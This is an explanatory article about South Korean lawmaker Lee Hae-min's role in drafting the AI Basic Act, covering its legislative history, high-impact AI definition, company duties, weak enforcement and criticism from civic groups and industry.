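# Lee Hae-min and the Safety Provisions of South Korea's AI Basic Act

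## Who Lee Hae-min is and what the AI Basic Act requires

Lee Hae-min (이해민) is a South Korean politician and former Google product manager who wrote one of the 19 bills behind the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it has been in force since 22 January 2026. Lawyers writing in English often call it the AI Framework Act. On 30 August 2026 the presidential office named Lee senior secretary for AI. The finished law binds companies less tightly than its list of duties suggests, which matters when judging how hard Lee pushed for safety rules.

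Lee came to politics late, from the technology industry. *청와대 AI 정책 맡는 이해민은 누구…구글 거쳐 국회서 AI 입법 주도* (김, 2026) gives the fullest account of Lee's career. Lee joined Google Korea in 2007 and spent about 15 years as a product manager there and at the company's American headquarters, working on Google's knowledge graph, Korean speech recognition, mobile search and the Korean launch of Android. In 2022 Lee left to become chief product officer of Opensurvey, a Korean data company.

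Two years later the Rebuilding Korea Party recruited Lee as a candidate. Cho Kuk, a former justice minister, had founded the centre-left party in March 2024, about five weeks before the general election, as a breakaway from the much larger Democratic Party. It holds 12 of the Assembly's 300 seats. Voters fill part of the Assembly from party lists, and Lee entered from third place on the party's list. Lee joined promising to build up the science and IT sector, open public data and support young scientists. The pledge, as 김 quotes it, does not mention AI risk.

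Lee joined the science committee, which handles the science ministry's bills and oversees both the ministry and broadcasting. Broadcasting is one of the most partisan subjects in Korean politics, and parties tend to choose committee members with it in mind. In June 2024 eleven of the twenty members were former journalists and three had a background in science or technology, according to law professor Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Lee's professional experience shipping software was rare there. Park also describes committee members as eager to be first with an AI law and as working closely with the ministry to pass it. In a footnote, Park gives the example of Lee, whose office issued a press release in June 2025 about an Assembly award for enacting the Act.

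### From the first bills to the final vote

The law took more than four years to pass. A lawmaker introduced the first bill in July 2020, in the Assembly that sat until May 2024. The labour researcher 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, counts 13 general AI bills proposed by members of that Assembly, while Park counts 11. A subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023, but it stalled over a clause the science ministry wanted, which declared that the state would allow AI first and regulate it later. Civic groups attacked the clause, and in August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended removing it. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended.

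Members of the next Assembly, including Lee, started again and submitted 21 bills, 19 of which the science committee merged. Of those 19, five came from the People Power Party, which then held the presidency, twelve from the opposition, including Lee's, and two from both sides jointly, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). 양 sorts some of the bills into those that leaned towards promoting the industry and those that leaned towards protecting basic rights, and each group has sponsors from both camps. For example, Bae Jun-young of the ruling party wrote one of the rights bills, and Chung Dong-young of the opposition wrote one of the promotion bills.

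In committee on 3 September 2024, Lee said the dispute over the bills was between a European model of regulation and an American model of promotion. Lee argued that the two models were moving closer together and that the Korean law should strike a balance between them. Members even argued about the title, and whether the law should be for the development of "AI" or of "the AI industry".

A subcommittee merged the bills in November 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. It removed the allow-first clause and replaced "high-risk AI", the term in the EU's AI Act, with "high-impact AI", the category Lee had proposed, though Park traces the wording to a Canadian bill that has since expired. The full science committee approved the merged bill on 26 November.

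Park is not a neutral observer, having advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU and later helped draft proposals for amending the Act. But Park was close to the process, and reports that ministry officials have informally implied that they mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting the industry, and that the regulatory half was included to win the support of civic groups and progressive lawmakers. Most of the Act's text concerns plans, institutions and subsidies, which is consistent with that account.

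The bill next went to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews bills from other committees before the final vote. It met on 17 December, two weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol's short-lived declaration of martial law, which influenced the debate. Article 4(2) exempts AI for defence or national security, with the exempt systems to be specified by presidential decree. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party pointed out that someone had just tracked lawmakers' locations and asked whether the exemption would cover such a use, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Science minister Yoo Sang-im replied that separate laws could follow. Another member, Lee Geon-tae, said that this one clause seemed to remove half of the law's scope. A ruling-party member objected to the ministry's new power to investigate companies, which the merged bill had added.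 The committee still approved the text that day, as its chairman wanted to pass the law first and fix it later by amendment.

The plenary vote took place on 26 December, the last date listed in the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT announced in *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024) that companies would have a year to prepare. The government promulgated the law on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. South Korea was the second to enact a general AI law, after the EU, but according to Park it was the first to bring one fully into force.

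### Whom the law covers

The Act has 43 articles, but only six, Articles 31 to 36, place specific duties on companies. Those duties apply to "AI business operators", a term that covers firms that develop and supply AI and firms that offer products or services using AI that others developed.

The Act also distinguishes between users and affected persons. A "user" is someone who receives an AI product or service. An "affected person" is someone on whom it has a significant effect, whether or not they use it. When an employer buys software to screen job applications, the employer is a user, while an applicant the software rejects is only an affected person. Most of the Act's duties are owed to users. Park considers this a basic mistake, arguing that AI risk rules, like environmental rules, should protect anyone the product may harm.

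High-impact AI has a definition in two parts, and a system must meet both. It must have the potential for a significant effect on human life, safety or fundamental rights, and someone must be using it in an area that the law lists. Article 2(4), in the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), names ten areas:

- energy supply
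- drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations
- judgments that weigh on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of pupils

An eleventh item lets the government add areas by decree.

The EU's scheme has four tiers (prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk systems), while the Korean law puts most obligations on one high-impact category and adds transparency rules for generative AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025). The Korean Act has no list of prohibited AI. But conduct that other laws already forbid, such as invading someone's privacy, stays illegal when a company does it with AI, according to the law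 firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

### The duties, article by article

Article 31 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A company that offers a product or service using high-impact or generative AI must notify users in advance. A company that provides generative AI must also mark the output as AI-generated. If sound, images or video are hard to tell from the real thing, the company must label them so that users can clearly recognise them as AI-generated, although it may label artistic works in a way that does not spoil them. Park attributes the overlap between the two labelling rules to a drafting error and sees a larger gap in the Act's failure to cover private individuals who use these tools, who make most deepfakes.

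Article 32 is aimed at the most powerful systems. It applies once the computation used to train a system passes a threshold, which the enforcement decree later set at 10^26 operations. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. Park links the article to the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits and to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

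Articles 33 to 35 deal with high-impact AI. Article 33 requires operators to check for themselves whether a system is high-impact before they supply it. If they are unsure, they may ask the ministry to confirm, but they are not required to.

Article 34 holds the main safety duties. Anyone who provides high-impact AI, or a product built on it, must:

- draw up and run a risk management plan
- plan how to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data, as far as that is technically feasible
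- run a plan for protecting users
- put people in charge of overseeing the system
- keep documents that can prove all this

The presidential AI committee can add to the list. The ministry publishes the details of each measure, but under the second paragraph it may only "recommend" that companies follow them. Companies must therefore fulfill the duty, but they don't have to follow the ministry's guidance on how to do so.

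Article 35 is weaker still. Before offering a product that uses high-impact AI, a company "shall endeavor" to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. A company that makes some show of effort but skips the assessment has arguably not broken the law. Companies do have a commercial incentive to complete one, because public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed. Park counts this as the only company duty that protects affected persons rather than users, so the people with the least say over a system are covered by the weakest duty.

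According to DLA Piper, Article 3(2) gives affected persons a right to ask for a clear explanation of how an AI system reached its result, as far as is technically and reasonably feasible. But this right is listed among the Act's basic principles, and the Act sets no fine for violating it.

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Article 36 requires a foreign operator above certain size thresholds, with no address or office in the country, to appoint a domestic representative. The representative submits the safety results under Article 32, applies for confirmations under Article 33 and supports the firm's compliance with Article 34. The legal publisher Chambers explains that the law treats a representative's breach of the rules as the foreign firm's own.

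### What happens to a company that ignores them

The maximum fine under Article 43 is KRW 30 million (about USD 20,000), a trivial sum for any company able to train a model at the Article 32 threshold. Which breaches can lead to a fine matters more than its size, and Shin & Kim and DLA Piper list the same breaches.

| Duty | Binding or encouraged | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to users, Art. 31(1) | Binding | Fine |
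| Labelling of AI output and deepfakes, Art. 31(2) and (3) | Binding | Investigation, then an order; fine for defying the order |
| Safety of very large systems, Art. 32 | Binding | Investigation, then an order; fine for defying the order |
| Checking whether a system is high-impact, Art. 33 | Binding, though asking the ministry is optional | No fine, and not among the grounds for investigation |
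| Safety measures for high-impact AI, Art. 34 | Binding, though the ministry's detailed measures are a recommendation | Investigation, then an order; fine for defying the order |
| Impact assessment, Art. 35 | Encouraged | None |
| Domestic representative, Art. 36 | Binding on foreign firms above the thresholds | Fine |

The Act imposes fines only for failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying an order from the ministry. A hospital software supplier that fails to tell its customers that the product runs on high-impact AI is immediately liable for a fine. If the same supplier has no risk management plan and nobody overseeing the system, it can be fined only after the ministry has investigated under Article 40 and ordered it to stop or correct the violation, and it has ignored that order. The ministry may investigate when it finds or suspects a violation,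 or when it receives a report or complaint. Orders are a stronger enforcement tool than fines, since suspending a product can cost a company far more than KRW 30 million, but their use depends entirely on the ministry, which the Act also makes responsible for helping the industry grow.

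## What Lee proposed: regulating impact and protecting affected people

Lee filed an AI bill on 11 November 2024, 15 days before the science committee approved its merged text, which left outsiders little time to comment on Lee's bill. Four civic groups had published a detailed opinion on the pending bills, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), on 31 October, but it covers only the 11 bills that existed then. Lee's seat on the committee probably mattered as much as the bill did.

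### The bill and what became of it

The title translates as the Bill on the Promotion of the AI Industry and the Use of AI. Sixteen members, including Lee, signed the bill. Shin & Kim (2024) summarised it in a weekly digest of new legislation. According to the bill's stated reasons, Korea needed both support for the industry and suitable rules, because the United States, the EU and China were all building legal frameworks to support AI while managing its dangers, and ChatGPT had shown how large and fast the changes could be. Article 1 included both aims in the law's purpose, along with a "human-centred" AI society.

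Lee's bill is clearly more protective than the one Chung Dong-young filed the same day. The reasons given in Chung's bill are entirely about competitiveness: the United States had taken about 62% of the USD 141.9 billion invested in AI worldwide in 2023, and Korea needed a legal basis for catching up. But two days later Jeon Yong-gi proposed compulsory labels for AI-generated content online, with punishment for anyone who supplied it unlabelled for profit. Shin & Kim's summary of Lee's bill includes no penalties. This is weak evidence that the bill had none, because a six-point summary could easily leave out a penalty clause.

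| Subject | Lee's bill, as summarised | Enacted Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI and affected persons | Definitions in Art. 2 | Definitions in Art. 2 | Kept |
| Support for technology and industry | Arts. 15–22, including exemptions from existing regulation | Arts. 13–26 | Kept and enlarged, though exemptions have no article of their own |
| Ethics, verification and certification | Arts. 23–25 | Arts. 27, 28 and 30 | Kept, with state support for certification |
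| Protection from high-impact AI | Arts. 26–29, for users and affected persons | Art. 34, with a protection plan for users; Art. 35, an impact assessment that companies must try to carry out | Narrower for affected persons |
| Labelling, very large models, foreign firms' representatives, fines | Absent from the summary | Arts. 31, 32, 36 and 43 | In the Act, with no visible counterpart in Lee's bill |

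The fourth row shows the clearest loss. Lee's bill provided for measures to protect "users and affected persons" from high-impact AI, but the protection plan that Article 34 requires of companies covers only users.

How much Lee gave up depends on what those measures were. The Korean word in the summary is *sichaek*, which normally refers to government actions. Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates it as "policy measures" in the titles of several of the Act's articles, such as those on training data and data centres, which require the state to act. If Lee's four articles mainly required ministries to make policy, then the Act is stricter on companies than Lee's bill was, even though Article 34 omits affected persons. If they bound companies directly, the committee weakened them. The summary's phrase "measures and the like" fits either reading.

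Lee's bill had provisions on verifying and certifying that AI is safe and trustworthy, but the summary does not show whether companies had to go through this process. The Act does not require them to, though Article 30 has the state support the process. Shin & Kim advise companies that want government contracts to prepare for certification, because public bodies must consider certified high-impact products first.

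### Impact instead of risk

On 28 November, two days after the committee vote, Lee took questions from reporters for more than two hours at a study session on the Act. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"* gives Lee's reasons for the new term.

Lee started from the fact that companies can build an enormous number of services on one AI model. Lawmakers can place duties on the people who create those services or use them directly, but a law written around those two groups can miss other people the services affect. Lee wanted the law to regulate impact so that it would protect them too.

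Lee's short answer left out part of the case for using the word "impact" rather than "risk." "Risk" suggests the chance that a product will go wrong, but software that sorts job applications can work exactly as intended and still determine who gets an interview. A rejected applicant has a stake in how the software works even if nothing malfunctioned, and "impact" describes that situation better.

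Some of the Act's critics share this starting point. In the interview *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), Jang Yeo-kyung puts affected persons at the centre of a human rights approach to AI. Jang is executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, which co-signed the October opinion. Jang gives the examples of a patient whose hospital uses a cancer diagnosis tool and a job applicant whom a company assesses with AI. On this view, both should have their own rights, regardless of the contract between the developer and the hospital or employer.

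Lee told the reporters that the industries the two terms cover "are not significantly different" and that the difference between the terms is philosophical. Lee called "high-impact" a more developed version that had come out of longer deliberation.

The enacted definition supports the concession. It still covers systems that may endanger people, so risk remains part of it, and the list of areas mostly determines which systems qualify. A system that deeply affects people is not high-impact AI if its use is missing from the list, though Lee pointed out that the law leaves room to add uses nobody can yet imagine. 박, a reporter for the news site MyDaily, found companies complaining within days that the new term was unclear.

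A law that uses the word "risk" can still protect bystanders, as Park's comparison with environmental rules shows. The separate definition of an affected person was the more important part of Lee's bill, and it would have worked equally well beside the term "high-risk AI". How much protection that definition gives depends on which duties the law attaches to it.

### The celebrity's voice

Lee's example of an affected person was a celebrity whose voice was used to train a voice model. The celebrity may never use the model, so duties that its makers owe to users do not protect them.

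The Act defines an affected person as someone significantly affected by an AI product or service, so whether the celebrity qualifies depends on how the company uses the voice. If the company trains a model on the voice from old broadcasts but never releases the model, it has taken something from the celebrity, but no product has affected them yet, and the definition probably doesn't apply. The definition fits much better if the company sells a service that speaks in the celebrity's voice and advertisers use it instead of hiring the celebrity. It therefore fits worst in the case Lee described, the use of the voice in training.

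Even a celebrity who meets the definition gets little from it. Voice generation is not one of the ten listed areas, so a voice model is not high-impact AI, and Articles 34 and 35 do not apply to it, unless someone uses it in one of those areas or the government adds a new area that covers it. This is awkward because Lee offered the example to explain why the law needed a high-impact category. Article 32 is unlikely to help either, because an ordinary voice model would need far less computation than the article's threshold.

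The labelling rules do apply, so listeners should be able to tell that the celebrity never said the words, and the celebrity can complain to the science ministry if the label is missing. This is probably the most useful protection the Act offers the celebrity, but a label does not stop the imitation or get the celebrity paid for it.

The celebrity could also invoke the principle in Article 3 that affected persons should be able to get an explanation of an AI system's result. But someone in this position wants to know whether the company used their recordings, who gave permission, and whether the company will remove them, and an explanation of the result doesn't address those questions.

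Jang's proposals come much closer. People would have a right to know that a company has used their data to train AI, and a right to opt out. They would also have a right to an explanation of the algorithm, which Jang would support by requiring companies to keep documentation and allowing regulators to investigate. Finally, Jang proposes rights over AI's long-term effects in particular fields. The celebrity needs the rights to know and to opt out, but the Act does not require companies to provide either. Its article on training data, Article 15, is meant to help companies obtain data. According to DLA Piper, an amendment that the Assembly passed in December 2025 defined "training data", but a definition alone does not let people object to the use of their data.

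Other laws fill some of the gap. 양 cites Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act as the source of a right to consent and a right to know when AI is involved. But that article covers automated decisions about a person, so it helps a rejected job applicant more than a celebrity whose voice has been copied. Copyright might have been a better route, but Asia Business Daily reported that the Legislation and Judiciary Committee passed the bill without settling its members' disagreement about copyright in AI data.

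Lee would probably accept much of this. In the November interview, Lee compared writing a basic act to building a framework, flexible enough for lawmakers to later add specific laws for particular fields. On that view, the Act only had to establish affected persons as a legal category, and a later law on voices or training data could give them rights. This is a reasonable defence of defining affected persons without giving them rights, but it is weaker for Article 34, where lawmakers were already writing detailed duties for high-impact systems and could have named affected persons alongside users.

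Job applicants and patients are somewhat better protected than the celebrity, because hiring and medical devices are on the list. The Article 34 duties on the supplier of a hiring system should benefit applicants, though applicants cannot demand that the supplier fulfill them. A hospital that buys a diagnosis tool is a user, so the law protects it as a customer and imposes no duties on it to protect the patient. Jang thinks the Act's biggest problem is that it exempts hospitals and companies that use AI directly in their own work.

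### Regulation as a way to promote the industry

Lee had already called in committee for a balance between the European and American models. Lee told the reporters that Europe had produced one regulation after another since the GDPR, its general data protection law, and now worried about why no big technology companies emerged there. The United States had first promoted the industry, but ethical problems eventually led it to regulate. Lee said Korea was about three years behind and needed something in the middle.

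The Act does combine the two approaches, and 양 judges that it puts somewhat more weight on promotion. It has the European form, a single law for every sector. Lee's account of how the American approach changed is less certain. Park, writing in 2026, still describes the United States as regulating AI mostly by sector or context, so any movement towards Europe had not produced a general law.

Lee went further than asking for balance, saying that although the purpose of the Basic Act was regulation, "the greatest purpose of regulation should be promotion". Lee compared AI with the car industry, which developed under traffic rules such as traffic lights. This is a good argument. People buy cars partly because they can predict what other drivers will do, and a hospital or bank may be more willing to buy AI if it knows that suppliers have to meet common standards. Similarly, public bodies give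 priority to certified and assessed products, which makes safety work a commercial advantage.

But traffic lights also protect pedestrians, who correspond to the Act's affected persons, by restricting drivers. A driver can be fined just for running a red light, while a company that ignores Article 34 can be fined only if it then defies an order from the ministry. Lee's analogy therefore supports stricter duties than the ones in the Act, but Lee's stated principle that promotion is the greatest purpose of regulation does not. Under that principle, a rule that protects applicants or patients is easy to justify when it also makes customers more confident, and hard to justify when it only costs companies money.

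Lee's plans for promoting the AI industry were more concrete than those for protecting people. Lee divided the industry into companies that run data centres, develop models or build services, and argued that each group needs different help. For Lee, the most important step was to open up public data in a form that lets machines read any text a human can. This would give companies more to train on and encourage start-ups. Lee had also proposed a bill on publishing court judgments, and told the reporters that it was meant to help the AI industry. For large companies with data centres, Lee wanted publicly supported renewable electricity that would meet RE100, a standard under which a company runs entirely on renewable power.

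Articles 15 and 25 of the Act direct the government to adopt policies on data and data centres respectively. Court judgments are harder to reconcile with Lee's own ideas, because they contain many details about people who went to court for other reasons. A litigant whose case ends up in a training set is in much the same position as the celebrity whose voice was copied. In the interview, Lee recommended the judgments to companies as data but did not explain how the law would protect the people in them.

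Lee took up the subject of courts again in July 2025, proposing two bills described in Asia Business Daily's *Let's Boost Legal Services with AI*. One would have the government support legal technology companies, partly by opening public data. The other, an amendment to the Court Organization Act known as the Court AI Disclosure Act, was meant to strengthen the public's right to know.

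## Objections from civil society and industry, and Lee's answers

Lee wanted a law halfway between the European and American approaches. Civic groups thought the Act did too little for the people AI may harm, while companies, some legal scholars and an American think tank thought it regulated too much or too vaguely. Lee and the science ministry mostly answered both sides by saying that later laws and decrees could fix the problem.

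### What the civic groups wanted

In July 2024 an alliance of 14 civic groups planned to submit its own AI bill (Yoo 2024, *South Korean civic groups to draft own AI bill*). The alliance thought the government and the main parties were ignoring calls to protect people affected by AI. Jang recalls that the groups spent the summer drafting the bill and were ready to have it introduced in August, but found that lawmakers had already filed 19 others. That number can't be right for August, because Jang's own institute counted only 11 at the end of October. Jang does not name a lawmaker who was willing to sponsor the groups' bill, and by October four of the groups were commenting on other people's bills instead.

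That commentary, the October opinion, is the best record of their demands. They wanted the law to name and ban certain uses of AI, and to require every business that uses high-risk AI to assess the AI's effect on human rights. One bill, by Lee Hoon-ki of the Democratic Party, had an assessment clause, but it only called on companies to make an effort, as the Act does. The groups also wanted people subject to an AI decision to be able to get an explanation, object, and complain to a regulator. Hwang Hee's bill came closest, but it gave these rights to "users", and the groups asked whether that included someone whose welfare claim is assessed by a computer.

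They also wanted penalties, since almost none of the bills punished a company for neglecting its duties. The science ministry had told them that penalties needed a social consensus, and they asked why the other provisions did not need one. They wanted an independent regulator because they thought the ministry cared mainly about promoting the industry.

The groups said the harm had already begun, citing a November 2023 accident in which an industrial robot mistook a worker for a box and crushed the worker to death. They asked lawmakers to consider adding machinery that requires safety inspections to the high-risk list. The Act's list does not include such machinery, so a similar robot would probably not count as high-impact AI today.

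They also asked that companies disclose a summary of their training data, so that people could find out whether a company had used their work or personal information. At the Legislation and Judiciary Committee in December, a culture ministry official made a similar last-minute proposal that developers of generative AI disclose a list of their training data, Asia Business Daily reported. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called the idea unacceptable, and science minister Yoo Sang-im said the government had settled the matter that morning. The clause would have helped the celebrity in Lee's example more than any provision in the final Act.

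The groups' clearest success was the removal of the "permit first, regulate later" clause. The fullest history of that dispute is *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report from Jang's institute and the digital rights network Jinbonet. (Chang is another spelling of Jang, and this Lee is a teachers' union official.) After the ministry dropped the clause, two bills in the new Assembly brought it back, and the groups had to oppose it again. Chang and colleagues say that the ministry made few other changes, and that it told companies in closed meetings that it had included civil society's objections only minimally.

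Jang also counts the definition of an affected person as a gain for the groups. They had been pressing for the rights of affected people for months before Lee filed a bill containing that definition, so Lee may have taken the idea from them. However, Lee did not mention them when explaining the definition.

Jang blames the rest of the outcome on lobbying. Jang says that members of the subcommittee that reviewed the bills had filed most of them, and that the texts differed by only a few clauses. According to Jang, industry had also used several similar bills in an earlier fight over insurance law, because they gave lobbyists fallbacks. Eight of the 11 AI bills did define high-risk areas in much the same way, according to the October opinion, but members could have copied the previous Assembly's merged bill, which was already public. Jang offers no evidence that companies arranged the bills,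 and does not accuse Lee of taking part.

Oh Byoung-il, the president of Jinbonet, went further in an article for APC, an international association that supported the research by Chang and colleagues. Oh wrote that no lawmakers had fought to protect people from the risks of AI. This is too strong, since Hwang Hee proposed rights for users, Kwon Chil-seung proposed a clause on prohibited AI, and two Democratic Party members later criticised the defence exemption.

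### The case for a smaller law

The science committee heard the opposite case at a public hearing on 24 September 2024, where many participants preferred a short law. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, asked for a minimal set of standards that lawmakers could amend as public debate went on, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly*. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the law to contain only principles that apply in every sector, with separate rules for each field. Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, one of the groups behind the October opinion, argued for effective enforcement.

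Choi's proposal closely resembles the flexible framework that Lee described two months later. On the law's structure, Lee was closer to those who wanted less regulation than to the civic groups.

Choi was not satisfied with the Act either. On 25 February 2025 the Korean AI Law Society, which Choi leads, formed a committee of 65 experts to study amendments. Its five groups covered subjects including the law's scope, companies' duties, investigations and sanctions, and special provisions to support innovation. Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* describes two complaints about the wording, one about "high-impact AI", which triggers several duties, and one about the demand that developers pursue "safety, reliability, and accessibility". Companies said it was hard to build products to such vague standards. They also hoped the committee would remove regulations from the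 Act. A senior ministry official replied that the ministry had decided to pass the law first and supplement it later because AI was developing so quickly.

The most detailed criticism from this side is *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a non-profit think tank in Washington that describes itself as independent and non-partisan. Its stated mission is to promote policies that speed up innovation and raise productivity, and one of the report's two authors works at its centre for Korean competitiveness. In line with that mission, ITIF likes most of the Act's industrial policy but wants to rewrite nearly all of the company duties in Articles 31 to 36.

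Some of ITIF's reasons are good. It points out that people can remove watermarks from AI-generated images, and that labels do little about fraud or stolen work. It also argues that training computation is a poor guide to danger, because developers can make a model much more influential with small adjustments after training. It wants the state's AI Safety Research Institute to test systems once they are in use and publish the results.

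ITIF's main objection to Articles 33 to 35 is that they reward paperwork. A company can document every step of its risk management and still sell a hiring system that treats applicants unfairly. ITIF wants each ministry to set measurable targets for AI in its own field and have the national standards institute design the tests. This could protect applicants better than the Act does, if the targets are demanding.

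But regulators need records as well as tests. Jang recalls the privacy regulator's investigation of Iruda, a chatbot its developer had trained on people's private messages. The regulator asked how many of those people were under 14, and the developer said it didn't know because it had kept no record. Testing the chatbot's behavior would not have answered that question.

ITIF and the civic groups partly agree on penalties. The civic groups had pointed to the EU, where a company that uses prohibited AI can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. ITIF wants tougher sanctions for repeated or systemic breaches, along with warnings and a grace period for companies that are still adapting. But it attaches the tougher sanctions to Article 42, which punishes people who leak companies' secrets, as ITIF explains in the Korean edition. The fines for companies are in Article 43.

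A contributor to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote in an opinion piece that the ministry's draft decree of September 2025 favoured industry so heavily that the law's regulation was largely symbolic. This criticism and ITIF's complaint that the Act is too strict can both be right, since a duty can create a lot of paperwork for a company even if the government rarely punishes anyone for neglecting it.

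### Prohibited AI

At the November 2024 session, reporters asked Lee about civil society's anger that the Act did not prohibit any uses of AI. Lee answered that regulation must be practical and that "you cannot regulate imagination", according to Asia Business Daily. Lee also said that later laws could add rules.

The civic groups had not asked lawmakers to ban anything imaginary. Four weeks earlier, in the October opinion, they had named four examples from the EU's list:

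- social credit scores, which parts of China have introduced
- the face database that the American company Clearview AI built from pictures on the internet
- live biometric identification of people at a distance, for example by their faces
- predictive policing

All of these existed when Lee spoke, and similar projects were under way in Korea. Chang and colleagues describe police plans for cameras that track people automatically, analyse their behaviour in real time and help predict crime. According to Oh, the police had reportedly finished developing and testing such cameras. In another project, the government gave AI developers facial recognition data from immigration control at Incheon Airport without the travellers' consent.

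EU law would not ban all of the police's plans. It bans predicting that someone will commit a crime only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits, and it lets police use live face recognition in some cases, such as searching for a missing person. Copying the EU's list into Korean law might therefore have left many of the plans legal, but the police would have had to explain why each system was allowed, which Korea's Act doesn't require.

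Lee could have made the better argument that the bans were unnecessary. Korea has no national social credit system, and its privacy law might already stop a Korean company from doing what Clearview did. The groups answered that companies will resist a ban if the state waits until they have built a product, and that outlawing a product after letting companies invest in it hurts the industry too. This seems right, and it should appeal to someone who thinks the main purpose of regulation is to promote industry, because banning a product before anyone sells it costs companies very little.

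Lee's point about later laws is stronger, and Jang partly agrees with it. Jang thinks health care and employment each need their own AI law, because the science ministry's main job is to promote advanced industries. But separate laws work better for hospitals and employers than for social scoring or face databases, which don't belong to any one field. Police AI does fall within one field, but the agencies that want the cameras would have a large say in any law about them. Until lawmakers pass such laws, the lack of a ban matters more than the lack of other rules, because a company or agency can start using a system that the public then struggles to remove.

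Lawmakers could also have built on Kwon Chil-seung's bill, the only one of the 11 with a clause on prohibited AI. That clause left the choice of what to ban entirely to a presidential decree. The civic groups disliked this because the bill wrote broad exceptions into law without specifying what was prohibited. The obvious compromise was to ban a few existing practices in the law and let the government add others by decree.

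The Act already works this way for high-impact AI, and Lee praised it for leaving room for uses nobody can imagine yet. Lee was thus willing to plan for the unknown if it required companies to manage a risk, but not if it required them to stop.

### How vague is "high-impact AI"?

Companies that complain about vagueness are partly objecting to the flexibility Lee wanted. The open-ended last item on the Act's list has no effect until the government names an area, although its wording in CSET's translation seems broad enough to cover almost anything. A company whose product is clearly outside the ten listed areas knows it is not covered today. It can't know whether the government will add its area next year, but companies in every regulated industry face that kind of uncertainty, and reasonable notice would solve most of the problem.

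The doubt is greater for companies inside the listed areas. Suppose a company sells hospitals software that schedules operations. Health care is on the list, and the software could delay an urgent operation, but most of the time it only moves routine appointments. The Act does not define how large or how likely an effect must be to count as significant. If the company guesses wrong, it either pays for safety measures it didn't need or breaks Article 34 without realising it. It can ask the ministry to confirm, which reduces the problem, but a small company may not know it has a reason to ask.

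양 makes a related criticism based on people's rights. The EU gives specific examples at each level of risk, so readers can see which rights a system might violate. The Korean list mostly names industries where AI could be dangerous, which gives companies and the public little idea of what to prepare for. For example, it does not name social security, even though 양 thinks software that decides who receives benefits should clearly count as high-impact AI.

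The civic groups also wanted clearer definitions. In October they complained that most of the bills defined AI as the electronic form of human abilities such as learning and judgment, which would cover old translation programs. ITIF has a similar objection to the Act's definition of an "AI system", which it fears could cover statistical models in spreadsheets. The groups wanted the law to use the OECD's definition and to include a longer, more specific list of high-risk uses, because the list would place heavy duties on companies. ITIF would instead limit the definition to machine learning systems with parameters that the provider or user does not know. That limit fits badly with Lee's idea of regulating AI by its impact, because it would exclude a bank that rejected borrowers with a formula written by its staff, however many people the bank turned away.

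Lee was right to want a category that could grow, because a fixed list would soon be out of date. But lawmakers could have kept that flexibility and still explained what the ten existing areas cover, with examples of systems that do and don't qualify. Instead, Article 33 lets the ministry publish guidelines with criteria and examples, so companies had to wait for the ministry to explain the law's central term.

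### The exemption for defence and national security

Oh calls the exemption in Article 4(2) a "toxic clause". In the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, Kim Yong-min asked about the tracking of lawmakers, argued that letting a presidential decree define the exemption meant excluding everything, and suggested treating defence AI as high-impact AI. Yoo Sang-im maintained that separate laws could follow.

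Lee Geon-tae also asked, in minutes that 양 quotes, why the law should stop applying to high-impact AI just because someone cites national security, when such AI by definition may endanger people's lives or basic rights. 양 writes that, in an extreme case, the exemption might allow a program that secretly collects and analyses citizens' biometric data.

Kim Kyung-man, the ministry official responsible for AI policy, replied that the EU's law does not cover national security either, and that security agencies have their own forum for it. He was right about the EU, but a separate forum protects people only if it produces rules, and the ministry did not promise any. The government can still keep the exemption narrow, because the clause covers only the systems that the decree specifies. The difficult cases will be dual-purpose systems, such as a camera network that the police use to find thieves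 and an intelligence agency uses to follow suspected spies.

Lee's view of the exemption is unclear. It did not come up in the published interview from November 2024, and the objections came from members of another committee. Yoo replied to them that later laws could fill the gap. Lee had given the same answer about prohibited AI, but may not have thought it was good enough for the security services.

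## Enforcement, amendments and Lee's move to the president's office

The Act left many of its thresholds and criteria to an enforcement decree, which the science ministry drafts and the president signs. Without the decree, the Act gave companies little detail on how far their duties went or which firms in the supply chain had to meet them, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The ministry promised a draft by the end of June 2025 but did not publish it until 8 September, and it opened a 40-day consultation on 12 November. President Lee Jae-myung signed the final version on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*.

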